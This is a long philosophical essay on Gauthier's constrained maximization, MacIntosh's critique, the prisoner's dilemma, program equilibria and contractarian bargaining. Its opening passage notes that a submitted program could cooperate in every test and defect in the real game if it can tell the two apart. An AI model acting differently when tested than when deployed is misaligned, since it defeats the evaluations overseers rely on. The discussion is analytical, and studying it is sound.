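All these forms of cooperation require that the program a player reads is the one that will act. Duclaux and colleagues make this condition precise with a model in which programs get only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but takes whatever action she likes, program equilibria without randomization produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

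Partial information can still be enough for cooperation if it reveals something about how a program will act. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged in simulated evolution. But when players can test a program without seeing its code, someone can submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the real game, if it can tell the two apart. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, and say their theorems don't show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

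These results also don't settle whether a useful disposition makes an act rational. A straightforward maximizer has good reason to submit FairBot if she expects Column to submit it too. She makes her only choice before the programs run, and she can't reconsider once Column's program has returned "cooperate". If she could then secretly replace FairBot with a program that defects, she would get 3 instead of 2, and Gauthier and his critics would still disagree about whether she should make the switch.

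## The objection that no immoral option is left

Most of Gauthier's critics deny that he has shown cooperation to be rational. Another objection grants him that result and asks whether it has anything to do with morality. If Row does best for herself by cooperating, she doesn't seem to be holding back from anything. MacIntosh credits an anonymous referee with a short version of this objection: if cooperating maximized a player's utility, it would "not be moral, only prudent". In full, the argument runs as follows:

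1. Moral restraint means forgoing a wrong that one could commit and has some reason to commit.
2. If an agent's restraint follows from her self-interest, either she cannot commit the wrong or she has no sufficient reason to commit it.
3. So an agent whose restraint follows from her self-interest is not really restraining herself.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because an agent can have some reason to do wrong without having sufficient reason. Suppose Row plays the repeated game against a grim partner, with a 0.9 chance of another round after each one. Defecting would gain her 1 immediately, which is some reason to defect, but not a sufficient one, because her expected total would fall from 20 to 12.

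An objector could repair the argument by strengthening the first premise, so that restraint requires a sufficient reason to do wrong. But then nobody could show that reason requires moral restraint, whether or not the proof began from self-interest, because a successful proof would show that the agent has no sufficient reason to do wrong, and therefore no restraint. The objector could instead strengthen the second premise and claim that self-interest leaves the agent with no reason at all to do wrong. This is true of only some self-interested agents, and it is false of Row in the repeated game.

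### Three senses of "live option"

Much of the disagreement comes from the idea of an option that is still open, or "live", which has at least three meanings.

An option may be live because the agent *can* take it. Philosophers dispute what this requires if earlier causes determine every event. According to a note introducing work by the philosopher Joseph Keim Campbell, G. E. Moore pointed out that even then you can do otherwise in one sense, because you would do otherwise if you chose to.

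An option may also be live because it *tempts* her. She wants something that it would bring, even if she wants something else more.

Finally, an option may be live because *reason permits* it, meaning she could weigh everything for and against it and choose it without being irrational.

Whether someone can do something, whether they are tempted to do it, and whether doing it would be rational are separate questions. A prisoner in a locked cell may long to rob a bank he cannot reach, and a nurse with the keys to the drug cabinet may never have wanted to steal from it. Row can defect against her grim partner, and the extra 1 may well tempt her, but on the standard theory of rational choice, defecting would be irrational.

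### MacIntosh's dilemma

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) asks what a constrained maximizer's disposition consists of. He finds support for two answers in *Morals by Agreement* and argues that neither gives Gauthier everything he wants.

On the *mechanism interpretation*, the disposition is a permanent device in the agent's psychology, such as a hard-wired trait, a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis. Row has good reason to acquire it, because Column will cooperate with someone who has it. From then on, it makes her cooperate with people like herself. When she makes her move, she would still rather have 3 than 2, but the mechanism prevents her from acting on that preference.

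On the *preference interpretation*, Row acquires a new desire to cooperate, for its own sake, with people who have the same desire. She still wants the highest payoff, but the new desire is strong enough to override that one. Suppose cooperating with such a person is worth an extra 1.5 to her. If Column is such a person, mutual cooperation is now worth 3.5 to her, while exploiting him is still worth 3. Even if he unexpectedly defected, she would do better by cooperating, getting 1.5 instead of 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant when she deals with people like Column, and she chooses it as a straightforward maximizer would.

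Gauthier's text gives evidence both for and against treating moral constraint as one of the agent's preferences. He writes that duty overrides advantage, and he denies that constrained maximization is just a clever disguise for straightforward maximization, which suggests that the constraint is a brake on the agent's preferences. But he also says that people comply with morality voluntarily, and that a just person has "internalized" the idea of mutual benefit, whereas Hobbes's egoists cannot internalize any standard except their own preservation and contentment. MacIntosh argues that what an egoist internalizes can only be a preference, so a constrained maximizer's internalized standard should be a preference too.

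If the disposition is a mechanism, Row's cooperation is constrained but not voluntary, because it doesn't come from what she prefers when she acts. It also isn't rational by Gauthier's own definition, on which a rational choice best satisfies the agent's present preferences. If the disposition is a set of preferences, her cooperation is voluntary and rational but not constrained, because she is doing what she most wants to do. MacIntosh thinks these are the only possibilities, since an agent's behaviour either expresses her preferences at the time of choice or doesn't.

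Several philosophers have looked for a way between the two. Gauthier could say that an act is rational whenever it comes from a rational disposition, but the reversion argument applies to that reply. The economist Amartya Sen can be read as proposing that players act as if they preferred to cooperate. MacIntosh asks why Row should act as if she had a preference she doesn't have, when acting on her real one would bring her more.

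Mintoff (2000), in *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible?*, answers MacIntosh directly. He frames the dilemma around whether Row can revoke her disposition. If she can, acting on it will no longer be rational when the time comes, and if she can't, acting on it isn't voluntary. Mintoff then offers an account of rational intention on which constraint can be both rational and voluntary. This account requires Row's intention to give her a reason to cooperate that remains after the intention has influenced Column. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that there is no reason left to drink the toxin by the afternoon will doubt that an intention can do this.

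### Campbell's defence of the mechanism

Richmond Campbell takes the mechanism side in *Moral Justification and Freedom* (1988). MacIntosh, whose *Two Gauthiers?* began as a response to a talk by Campbell, reports him as thinking that the disposition must be something like a stable reflex. A player who was free to reconsider would see that defection is dominant and defect, so only a reflex can give her partner any assurance.

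Campbell argues that the resulting act is rational because one should apply the standard of maximization to dispositions first and then to single choices. If players start with single choices, they defect, their dispositions are to defect, and they end up with 1 each. A theory under which people should maximize but end up with 1 instead of 2 is not what Gauthier calls "self-supporting".

MacIntosh replies that Campbell's order produces the opposite paradox. In his view, Row's disposition now maximizes but her choices don't, so she has rationally arranged to behave irrationally.

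Campbell's reading could still be right about how an egoist secures the benefits of cooperation, but it is less convincing as an account of moral restraint. People admire Odysseus's foresight in having himself tied to the mast, but they don't say he resisted the Sirens. If Row's reflex makes her cooperate, she deserves similar credit for acquiring it, but it is hard to see what further credit she earns when it operates.

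### MacIntosh's choice of the preference interpretation

MacIntosh gives up the claim that Row is constrained. He thinks this is a small loss, because a single standard then justifies everything she does. She maximizes by her old preferences when she changes them and by her new preferences when she cooperates.

This makes the success of Gauthier's argument depend on whom he is addressing. Some people already prefer to deal fairly with others who are fair, and the argument justifies that preference. Others lack the preference but could acquire it, and the argument gives them a reason to do so. A third group is psychologically incapable of caring about fairness. They can cooperate in a one-shot dilemma only if a mechanism forces them to, and in MacIntosh's view their cooperation is then irrational. The argument therefore answers Hume's knave only if he can change what he wants. MacIntosh finds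 a similar admission in Gauthier's last chapters, where a purely economic man with the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible in Plato's story, would have no reason to be fair.

MacIntosh also replies to the referee who called such conduct merely prudent. He says it would be odd to define moral acts as those that people must not want to perform. Even Kant required only that self-interest not be the agent's motive, not that a moral act go against her interest. Whether an act is selfish depends on the kind of preference behind it. Hobbes's subjects keep their covenants because they fear punishment, and someone who breaks a covenant and is sure of escaping punishment has everything that this fear made him want. By contrast, only cooperating with cooperators satisfies a preference for doing so.

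MacIntosh suspects that the demand for constraint has a historical cause. Since Hume, many philosophers have thought that no preference is irrational in itself, so they had no way to argue people into wanting to be moral. They instead looked for reasons to act against one's wants, and eventually came to regard acting against one's wants as part of morality itself.

This is a good answer to the charge that Row is only being prudent when she cooperates. She isn't calculating by then, and many people come to care about something they first took up for gain. But this answer leaves open whether her new preferences are moral. According to *No Place to Hide* (1996), *Artificial Morality* calls a justification of morality "fundamental" if it doesn't appeal to any moral concept. Such a justification can recommend new preferences only because they are profitable, whatever their moral quality. In MacIntosh's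 own solution, Row comes to prefer exploiting people who cooperate unconditionally. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh applies the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence. A government that hates harm, and that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, should revise its aims so that retaliating would serve them. The procedure that makes Row loyal to Column would make the government want to kill people for no further benefit.

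### The sacrifice that the new payoffs hide

New preferences can also make it harder to see what an agent gives up by cooperating. In Gauthier's 1967 paper, the sacrifice was explicit, because morality required some acts that were disadvantageous even after counting all their effects. Kuhn outlines a project that develops that paper's insights and defends it against game theorists who doubt that the prisoner's dilemma is a suitable tool for moral theory.

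In the prisoners' story, a change of preferences can hide a sacrifice. If both prisoners prefer to stay silent together, a table of their new preferences gives each of them the highest number for doing so. Yet each still serves a sentence that he could have avoided by confessing. The new numbers correctly record what he wants, but they no longer show the extra months he spends in prison because of his loyalty.

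MacIntosh concedes that cooperating fails to maximize by the player's original preferences, but says she doesn't mind, because she no longer has them. This is a fair answer to whether she has any reason for regret. It doesn't show how much morality demands of people, since a group that has learned not to mind its losses may still be losing a great deal. Measuring those losses still requires a table with the material payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, even if another table predicts the players' choices better.

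### Whether she must be able to do wrong

The first premise of the objection requires that the agent could have committed the wrong. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt attacked a similar requirement that philosophers had generally accepted, that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. He imagined that Black wants Jones to make a certain decision and can control what Jones decides, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide the other way. Jones, for his own reasons, decides as Black wishes, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

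Now suppose that Column has secretly installed a device that would make Row cooperate if she were about to defect. Row thinks of the extra 1 she could get by defecting, decides that it would be wrong to take it, and cooperates. Since the device played no part in what she did, it would be strange to say that its presence means she showed no restraint, although in one sense she gave up an advantage that she could never have had.

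Some philosophers resist Frankfurt's conclusion by asking how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then earlier events settled it, and people who think this rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the dispute matters less here because Frankfurt's example doesn't help Campbell. Black never uses his power, whereas Row cooperates because of her mechanism. So restraint may not require that the agent could have done wrong, but it does require that something other than her inability explains why she didn't.

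### Whether the wrong must tempt her

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a *holy will*, which by its nature always wills what the moral law requires. Kant says that there are no imperatives for such a will, because it already wills what they would command. Human beings have inclinations that can conflict with the moral law, so they experience the law as a constraint.

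Kant therefore agrees with part of the objection. An agent whom nothing tempts is under no constraint, so "restraint" is the wrong word for what she does. But he regards the holy will as perfectly good, so he would not accept that her conduct is unrelated to morality. Korsgaard's *Morality as freedom* describes a common reading of Kant that goes further. On this reading, people are free because they exist in a "noumenal" world, where desire and inclination do not influence them, and if they existed only there, they would always do as morality requires. Although Korsgaard says this view leads to several problems, it shows that freedom can be understood as something other than the constant possibility of acting wrongly.

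John McDowell draws a similar conclusion from Aristotle in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978). Aristotle distinguished a virtuous person from a continent one, who feels drawn to a wrong act but resists. McDowell says that when a virtuous person sees what a situation requires, opposing considerations are *silenced*. In that situation she doesn't count them as reasons at all, rather than weighing them and finding them lighter. On his view, an agent who still has to struggle falls short of full virtue.

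In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh's Row keeps her old desire for the highest payoff, but her new desire overrides it, so she resembles the continent person. Exploiting Column would give her something she wants, worth 3, and she passes it up for something worth 3.5. That is restraint in an ordinary sense, even though she maximizes. In the later *Preference's Progress*, she no longer has her old preferences and doesn't mind that her choice fails to serve them, which brings her closer to McDowell's virtuous person. The likeness is limited to her dealings with people like Column, because she sees someone's unconditional trust as an opportunity, which a virtuous person wouldn't.

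### Whether reason must permit the wrong

An objector might still say that a moral rule applies only to someone who can break it. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that a principle can't guide people if nothing they do would count as violating it. She is criticizing the view that people's ends are whatever they pursue. On that view, people always take the means to their ends, so telling them to do so is pointless. Binmore's way of assigning payoffs raises the same worry, because if the payoffs just record what Row would choose, she can't fail to maximize them, and "maximize your payoff" can't guide her.

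Douglas Lavin examined this line of thought in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004). He distinguished the requirement that some act count as breaking the principle from the stronger requirement that the agent herself be capable of breaking it, and he questioned whether the stronger one has any independent support. Lying would violate the moral law whoever did it, so the law meets the weaker requirement, but Kant's holy will is incapable of lying. If the stronger requirement were correct, the moral law would not apply to this will, the best possible one.

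Row meets both conditions on the preference interpretation, because she could misjudge Column and defect by mistake, or give in to her old desire in a weak moment. She meets only the weaker condition on the mechanism interpretation.

Neither condition requires that breaking the rule be *rational*. People often break rules of arithmetic, though they are never justified in doing so. An objector therefore shouldn't strengthen the first premise to require a sufficient reason for doing wrong. Kant thought that reason forbids every wrong act, but he did not infer that nobody acts morally.

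Kant did care about the motive. His example is a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same fair price as everyone else because it is good for business. The shopkeeper can cheat, and the extra money may tempt him, but Kant denies that his honesty has any moral worth, since he would cheat if that were more profitable. Applied to Row, this criticism concerns her reason for not wronging Column, and it holds however many options she has. If she cooperates only because she fears losing Column's cooperation in later rounds, she is in the shopkeeper's position. If she cooperates because exploiting Column would wrong him, it doesn't matter that cooperating also serves her interests.

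### The freedom to fall

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether to improve people's moral behaviour with drugs or other biomedical means. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that humanity should look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, because modern technology lets a few people do enormous harm. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris objected that this could take away the freedom to do wrong. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man able to stand "though free to fall". Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what one must, and that freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it.

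Persson and Savulescu reply that some people are already kind by nature and find certain acts unthinkable, and nobody considers them less free than people who have to fight an urge to be cruel. A treatment that made others more like them would therefore not make those others less free. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), they imagine a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when somebody is about to decide on a grave wrong such as murder, changing the person's mind without his noticing. They accept that the machine takes away the freedom to commit such acts, but say that people who never form these intentions act as freely as before, and that preventing murders may be worth the loss of freedom for those who do.

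Their reply is persuasive for treatments that change what people want, but Harris is right about cases where the machine intervenes. If the machine stops a would-be murderer, he has not refrained from murder. An innocent person it only watches is in the position of Frankfurt's Jones.

Harris also distrusts changes that bypass a person's reasoning. MacIntosh's proposal is less open to this objection than a pill is, because Row revises her preferences after thinking about what she stands to gain. MacIntosh quotes Gauthier as saying that people are autonomous because they can alter their preferences through self-critical reflection, even though they did not choose the ones they started with. Gauthier also wants society to bring up children to enjoy cooperating. He thinks this respects their autonomy if, as adults, they can examine and endorse the desire to cooperate.

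### Artificial agents

The same disagreement arises over which machines count as moral agents. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan 2022) cites an encyclopedia entry that gives several definitions. The weakest requires only that an agent be able to conform to some moral requirements, even if it responds only to fear of punishment. An intermediate definition accepts altruistic impulses as motives. The Kantian definition requires that the agent be able to rise above its feelings and act for the sake of the moral law.

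One survey that Arvan cites defines an artificial moral agent as software or a robot that can behave morally "or at least" avoid behaving immorally. A program would seem to qualify if someone had deleted its instruction to defect. The philosopher James Moor has a separate category for machines with ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount, though few people would call such a machine honest. Arvan notes that philosophers commonly hold that moral responsibility requires the ability to choose whether to do something, but disagree about what this ability involves. He leaves the matter open and uses "artificial moral agent" only as a label for the machines he wants to discuss.

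Danielson, who wrote programs of this kind, asked MacIntosh whether a mechanism really differs from a preference. Both select actions, and both keep operating regardless of why they were installed. MacIntosh answered that the difference is how the disposition fits with everything else the agent wants. She is doing what she wants if the disposition is part of the balance of her preferences, but she is a slave to it if it conflicts with the balance of her other preferences.

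This test is sensible for people, who want many things at once, but it gives no clear result for a program like FairBot, which consists of a single rule. FairBot has no other preferences for the rule to override or balance, so "it cannot defect against a cooperator" and "it does not want to" both describe the same code.

### Three ways to obtain a cooperative act

Someone who wants Row to cooperate can remove her other option, make it unprofitable or make it unwanted. These methods close the option in different senses:

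| | Can she defect? | Does defecting tempt her? | Does reason permit her to defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove the option** | No | Possibly | It would if she could |
| **Make it unprofitable** | Yes | Possibly | No |
| **Make it unwanted** | Yes | No, if the old desire is gone | No |

The last column uses the standard theory of rational choice.

A referee who accepts only the move "cooperate" is an external constraint that stops Row from defecting, while Campbell's reflex is an internal one. Under the referee, Row may still want the payoff of 3 as much as ever, and would have sufficient reason to take it if the referee looked away.

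A fine of 1.5 makes defection unprofitable, and so does a partner who will retaliate in later rounds. Row can still defect and may be tempted to, but it would now be irrational. Her situation is like the shopkeeper's. Anyone who relies on this method has to keep the penalty large and likely enough to deter her in every case, because she has no other reason to cooperate.

After her preferences change, Row can still defect but no longer wants to. The standard theory derives her reasons from her preferences, so the change that ends her temptation also makes defection irrational. If her old desire survives but is weaker than the new one, defection still tempts her even though it is irrational.

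Gauthier wanted a kind of restraint that is not in the table. His constrained maximizer can defect and would gain by it, and she may feel tempted, but she cooperates anyway because she thinks it is rational. Anyone would call that restraint, but it depends on the claim that the standard theory is wrong about what she can rationally do.

An observer who sees only that Row cooperated can't tell which method produced her choice. To find out, he would have to change her circumstances, such as by dismissing the referee or abolishing the fine. Row would then defect at the next safe opportunity if she still wanted the 3, and otherwise keep cooperating with Column.

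## How much of morality self-interest would yield

If Gauthier is right, Row has reason to cooperate with people who will cooperate with her, even when she could safely cheat them. This doesn't settle whom she should cooperate with, or on what terms. In the prisoner's dilemma the terms seem obvious because the game is symmetrical, but people can usually divide the gains from cooperation in many ways. A constrained maximizer does her part only if her share is close to what a fair bargain would give her. Much of the content of Gauthier's morality therefore comes from his theory of bargaining.

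### Dividing the gains

The bargain starts from an *initial position*, which is what each party would have without an agreement. Each party then claims the most she could get from the joint venture without leaving anyone else below that position. These claims usually add up to more than there is, so everyone has to concede something. A *relative concession* is the fraction of her possible gain that a party gives up:

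(claim − share) / (claim − initial position).

Gauthier's principle of *minimax relative concession* selects the agreement that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

*Morals by Agreement (Part 3)* (2010) works through one of Gauthier's examples. Adelaide would gain $500 from a joint venture if she took all the profit, and Ernest would gain $50 if he took it all. Neither gets anything alone. The possible agreements lie on a curve between these extremes, and the principle selects the point where Adelaide gets about $353 and Ernest about $35. She gives up $147 of her $500 and he gives up $15 of his $50, about 30% each. Anywhere else on the curve, one of them would concede a larger fraction.

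Ernest may complain that Adelaide gains ten times as much as he does, but she can answer that she also concedes ten times as much. In most bargains nobody could make this comparison, because different people's utilities have no common unit. Gauthier's principle avoids this problem by comparing concessions as fractions. He thinks equally rational people would agree to the result, since none of them can expect another to make a larger relative concession than she would make herself. He also shows that the principle makes the smallest relative gain as large as possible, and concludes that rational bargaining and justice coincide.

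In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the principle selects mutual cooperation. If the players can agree to a lottery, Row can claim up to 2.5, her average payoff from an even chance of exploiting Column or cooperating with him. That lottery leaves Column with an average of 1, the same as he gets from mutual defection. Column can also claim up to 2.5, so when both cooperate and get 2, each gives up a third of their possible gain. Repeated play also allowed a lopsided equilibrium in which Row averages 2.33 and Column 1.33, but there Column would give up seven-ninths of his possible gain.

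The richer party can still get further ahead when claims are treated impartially. In *Moral Artifice*, Gauthier (1988) imagines two investors, Mabel and Abel, who can earn 10% by pooling their savings. If each earned 10% on their own share, after seven years Mabel would have $1,169 and Abel $779. Under minimax relative concession, Mabel ends up with $1,238 and Abel with $710. Mabel earns less than 10% at first, but once she has $700 she could earn 10% alone, so Abel has to offer her better terms to keep her in the pool.

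Binmore doubts that there is any one set of rational terms. *Social Contract II* (Binmore, 1988) identifies Gauthier's rule as a version of a solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. Nash had proposed a different solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. Suppose two people divide 100 units and the second can use at most 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each, while Gauthier's gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, because the second can claim only half as much.

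In Binmore's view, nobody can say which division is rational without knowing how the parties negotiate. If they make simultaneous final demands, and are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, self-interested play leads approximately to Nash's solution. Another game leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it requires the players to bid probabilities and a referee to run lotteries. Binmore asks who would organize this game and why anybody would obey its rules. The same question applies to Gauthier's theory, since an egoist who could get more by ordinary haggling would need a reason to follow it.

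### Where the bargain starts

The result also depends heavily on the initial position. Suppose Row and Column can each grow 4 units of food alone, or a total of 11 by working together. If they start from 4 each, they divide the extra 3 evenly and get 5.5 each. But suppose Row, who is stronger, first takes 2 units from Column. They then start from 6 and 2, and the same rule gives them 7.5 and 3.5, so Row keeps the full 2 units she took.

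Lehning's *Right Constraints?* quotes Gauthier's statement that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". To secure such a position, Gauthier adds the *Lockean proviso*, which forbids people to better themselves by worsening the situation of others. He takes it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who wrote that a person who appropriates something must leave "enough, and as good" for everyone else. One person worsens another's situation by leaving her with less than she would have had in that person's absence. People may still do this to avoid a loss of their own. Under the proviso, Row and Column bargain from 4 each.

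Gauthier's proviso gives people rights before they agree to anything, which is surprising in a theory of morals by agreement. *Providing for Rights* observes that he has turned to natural rights theory for help. But *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that the proviso gives people wide liberties to use things and few rights to stop others from interfering, so it would not support the system of property Gauthier wants.

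Gauthier defends the proviso by arguing that victims won't keep bargains that reward their robbers. He can't say that theft is wrong, because he is trying to derive morality from premises that contain none. In a passage quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), he imagines someone who seizes the products of his labour and then proposes a deal. He writes, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply". He thinks cooperation on such terms is unstable, because it depends on ideology, entrenched history or superior technology to keep the victims in line.

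This gives Row a good reason to respect the proviso if she needs willing partners, but she may not need them enough. She gets 6 from raiding alone and would get 5.5 under the proviso. Column can refuse any other deal, but he then gets 2 instead of 3.5, while Row still gets more than under the fair agreement. Gauthier accepts that Column should go along with the worse terms here, but without being disposed to honour them once he can do better. He also concedes that differences in technology undermine the equal rationality his argument assumes.

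Other people can change Row's calculation. A fair venture is worth 1.5 to her, and if she has one with Column and another with a bystander, she ends up with 7. If she raids and both then refuse to deal with her, she ends up with only 6. The proviso is therefore in her interest when there are many potential partners and they will refuse to deal with people who break it.

### Threats

If Row can threaten to take something, she may not have to take it. In an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, a pianist and a trumpeter live on either side of a thin wall and have the same free hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone, but the trumpeter minds less than the pianist if they both play at once. Braithwaite's solution gives the trumpeter 27 evenings for every 16 it gives the pianist. The trumpeter gets more because he could better tolerate the noise if they failed to agree.

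John Harsanyi starts the bargain from the *threat point*, where each party does what would most strengthen his bargaining position. Gauthier rejects this because a person would have no reason to carry out a threat that would also hurt him, and because people who can all threaten one another would do better if none of them did.

The first reason fits badly with the rest of Gauthier's theory. He says Row can rationally dispose herself to cooperate even when defecting would benefit her more, and it is hard to see why she couldn't dispose herself to carry out threats too. He can answer that carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass his later test for plans. But an egoist who expects her threats to succeed still has reason to acquire the disposition to carry them out, if she can.

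Binmore objects that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one, and that anyone who wants threats to count must explain why the other party should believe them. This objection doesn't depend on a special theory of rationality. It excludes bluffs, but not threats that the stronger party would gain by carrying out, such as Row's raid.

The second reason, that everyone would be better off without threats, has the same weakness as Gauthier's 1967 thesis. It gives Row a reason to want a general ban on threats, but she has a reason to obey it herself only if her threats would provoke others or make her lose partners.

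### A bargain nobody made

Gauthier's bargain never took place. Eggers notes in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that modern contractarians explicitly describe their agreement as purely hypothetical. An obvious objection is that people aren't bound by a bargain they never made.

Suppose two farmers know that one of their harvests will fail, but not which. Both dislike risk, so they would have agreed in advance to share the surviving harvest of 10, which would guarantee each of them 5. But they never discussed it, and now one has 10 and the other has nothing. If they had made the agreement, the lucky farmer would have received protection against losing everything in return for her promise, and a constrained maximizer would then hand over 5. Without the agreement, she has received nothing, and the fact that she *would* have agreed doesn't give an egoist a reason to share. She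 would also have made countless other agreements in other circumstances, including very foolish ones if somebody had paid her enough. Gauthier has to explain why the hypothetical bargain in his theory counts when these others don't.

He answers that a society whose members follow these principles comes as close as possible to being a voluntary association. That may appeal to someone who already values voluntary association, but the Foole does not value it.

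An egoist could accept a more modest answer. Bargaining takes time and can break down, so people who know roughly what they would agree on can save trouble by going straight to it. The imaginary bargain then helps them settle on one of the many equilibria of repeated play, as shared ideas of fairness do in Binmore's theory. But Row would follow it because others expect her to, and she would have the same reason to follow a less fair arrangement if they expected that instead.

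### Those with nothing to offer

Hume imagined rational creatures living among us but too weak to resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, quotes Hume's conclusion that we would not "lie under any restraint of justice" in how we treated them. Hume thought our humanity would still require us to treat them gently. Gauthier can't add this requirement because he keeps sympathy out of his premises.

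Animals are in this position, and so are people with disabilities so severe that they will never contribute to a joint venture. People born two centuries from now can't do anything for anyone alive today. Eggers points out that their inability to consent doesn't exclude them, since the agreement is hypothetical for everybody. An egoist would gain nothing by bargaining with a trustee who represented them. The proviso doesn't help them, because it applies only between people who mean to cooperate.

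Being able to contribute is not enough to protect someone, either. As in repeated play, a powerless Column is unprotected even if he has something to offer. He is also unprotected if he is just a poor judge of character, so a theory that bases restraint on the risk of exclusion gives the least protection to people who are easy to fool.

Many philosophers think this is enough to refute the theory. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* discusses morality as mutual advantage in a history of excuses for cruelty, alongside the doctrines that animals are unconscious mechanisms or have no souls.

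Contractarians can reply that the powerless may gain moral standing because other people care about them. Morris considers a bargainer called Charles who insists that Becassine, who has nothing to offer, be given moral standing. With the standard payoffs, Row gains 1 by exploiting Becassine but loses 1 for each partner like Charles who stops cooperating with Row as a result, so two such partners are enough to protect Becassine. Morris came to accept L. W. Sumner's view that in a contractarian theory, who has moral standing depends partly on whom the bargainers care about.

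But if Charles's affections may influence the bargain, so may other people's dislikes. Gregory Kavka described an "Inequality Glutton", who wants to have more than other people. Morris suspects that others won't find it worthwhile to cooperate with gluttons until the gluttons give up that preference. This seems right for a few isolated gluttons, but a powerful majority that enjoys its superiority to a minority is harder to exclude.

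### The wrong kind of reason

Even when the theory forbids an act that is wrong, it may misidentify why the act is wrong. In 1912 the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard objected that convincing someone that keeping his promises will benefit him makes him want to keep them, but doesn't show that he ought to. Suppose an egoist steals the wallet of a man asleep on a train. On Gauthier's account, her mistake is departing from a way of choosing that would have served her better. The man's loss matters only because it explains why he would not have agreed to let people rob him. Most people would say that she wronged the man, and would blame her in a way they don't blame someone who saves too little for retirement.

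This differs from Kant's complaint about the shopkeeper, which concerned motives. Row might now spare Column entirely for his sake, but this theory would still justify her concern for him by its benefit to her.

The objection is less damaging if all reasons depend on what the agent cares about. On that view, a person who cares about the sleeping man already has a reason of the right kind, and Gauthier doesn't ask her to replace it. His argument is for the person who doesn't care, who would otherwise usually be said to have no reason at all. In *Moral Artifice*, Gauthier quotes his critic Jean Hampton, who accepts that anyone who believes in the objective value of human beings must explain what reason people have to respect it. The objection therefore counts heavily against Gauthier only if somebody can give that explanation. Until then, it shows that his theory leaves out something people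 believe about wrongdoing, but his opponents' theories may also be incomplete.

Gauthier also expects people who cooperate on fair terms to grow fond of one another. Friendship often develops this way, and people don't usually think a friend's affection is false because she benefits from the friendship. But this process depends on human psychology, and it gives an agent who never develops such feelings no reason to care about others.

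### Why begin with self-interest

Most people care about others, so assuming that they don't may seem odd, but Morris argues that the assumption makes possible a "fundamental evaluation" of morality, one that appeals to nothing morality has itself produced. If a society brought up its daughters to want only to serve their brothers, a bargain that took those wishes as given would justify the arrangement that created them. Morris compares this to consumer capitalism, whose critics aren't impressed that people freely buy a product if its makers also created the demand. He quotes Gauthier's claim that justice prevents sociability from becoming "a basis for exploitation". Annette Baier, another of Gauthier's critics, agreed that moralities based on affection carry this danger and that the problem was still unsolved.

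This is a better defence than saying that people are in fact selfish. But Morris conjectures that Gauthier can assume self-interest only if he gives up his subjectivism about value. On that view, whatever a person prefers on reflection is good for her, so it is hard to justify disregarding her preference that others do well.

The philosopher Jan Narveson, who defends a libertarian social contract, starts from the need for rules that everyone can share. People disagree about religion, what is valuable, and which moral intuitions to trust. A rule based on one group's intuitions gives the others no reason to obey it. But each person has reason to accept restrictions that serve her own aims, whatever they are, as long as others accept them too. Narveson concludes that such agreement is the only rational basis for common rules, and accepts that animals have no rights under it.

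Narveson's argument is persuasive when applied to people who need one another's restraint. It is weaker when applied to people who don't, because a dominant group may have no reason to accept any rule that protects the people it dominates. A critic can also argue that others may hold a wrongdoer to a rule even if it gives him no reason he recognizes.

### Which duties remain

Self-interest supports many everyday duties between people who deal with one another regularly, make comparable contributions, and can judge whom to trust. They have reason to keep their agreements, to be honest about things their partners rely on, and to take no more than a fair share of what they produce together. When they could cheat safely, their reason to comply also depends on Gauthier's argument for a disposition to cooperate.

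Self-interest would also yield some duties to help. Suppose a rescuer loses 1 unit of welfare and the victim gains 10. If two people are equally likely to be in either position, a rule requiring rescue gives each of them an expected gain of 4.5 per emergency, but someone who will never need rescuing gains nothing from it.

The duties not to rob, assault or enslave people are usually thought more basic than these, but deriving them from self-interest depends more on rough equality of power. Row has reason not to attack Column if he can resist or leave, or if enough of her partners would abandon her for it. If one group can take what it wants and doesn't need anyone's willing help, the argument gives it no reason to stop.

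Self-interest yields no duty to give without return. Hardin, in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls Gauthier's theory a partial theory of distributive justice because it covers only the gains from joint endeavours. Gauthier says, in a passage that Morris quotes, that it would be irrational to dispose oneself to make "unproductive transfers", which create no new goods and involve no exchange. That excludes any duty to support people who will never be able to repay, or to make sacrifices for distant generations. People who care about either group can still help them, and can refuse to cooperate with anyone who harms them. Animals would have the same kind of protection, so dogs would probably be better protected than rats because more people care about them.

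## What self-interested learning agents learn to do

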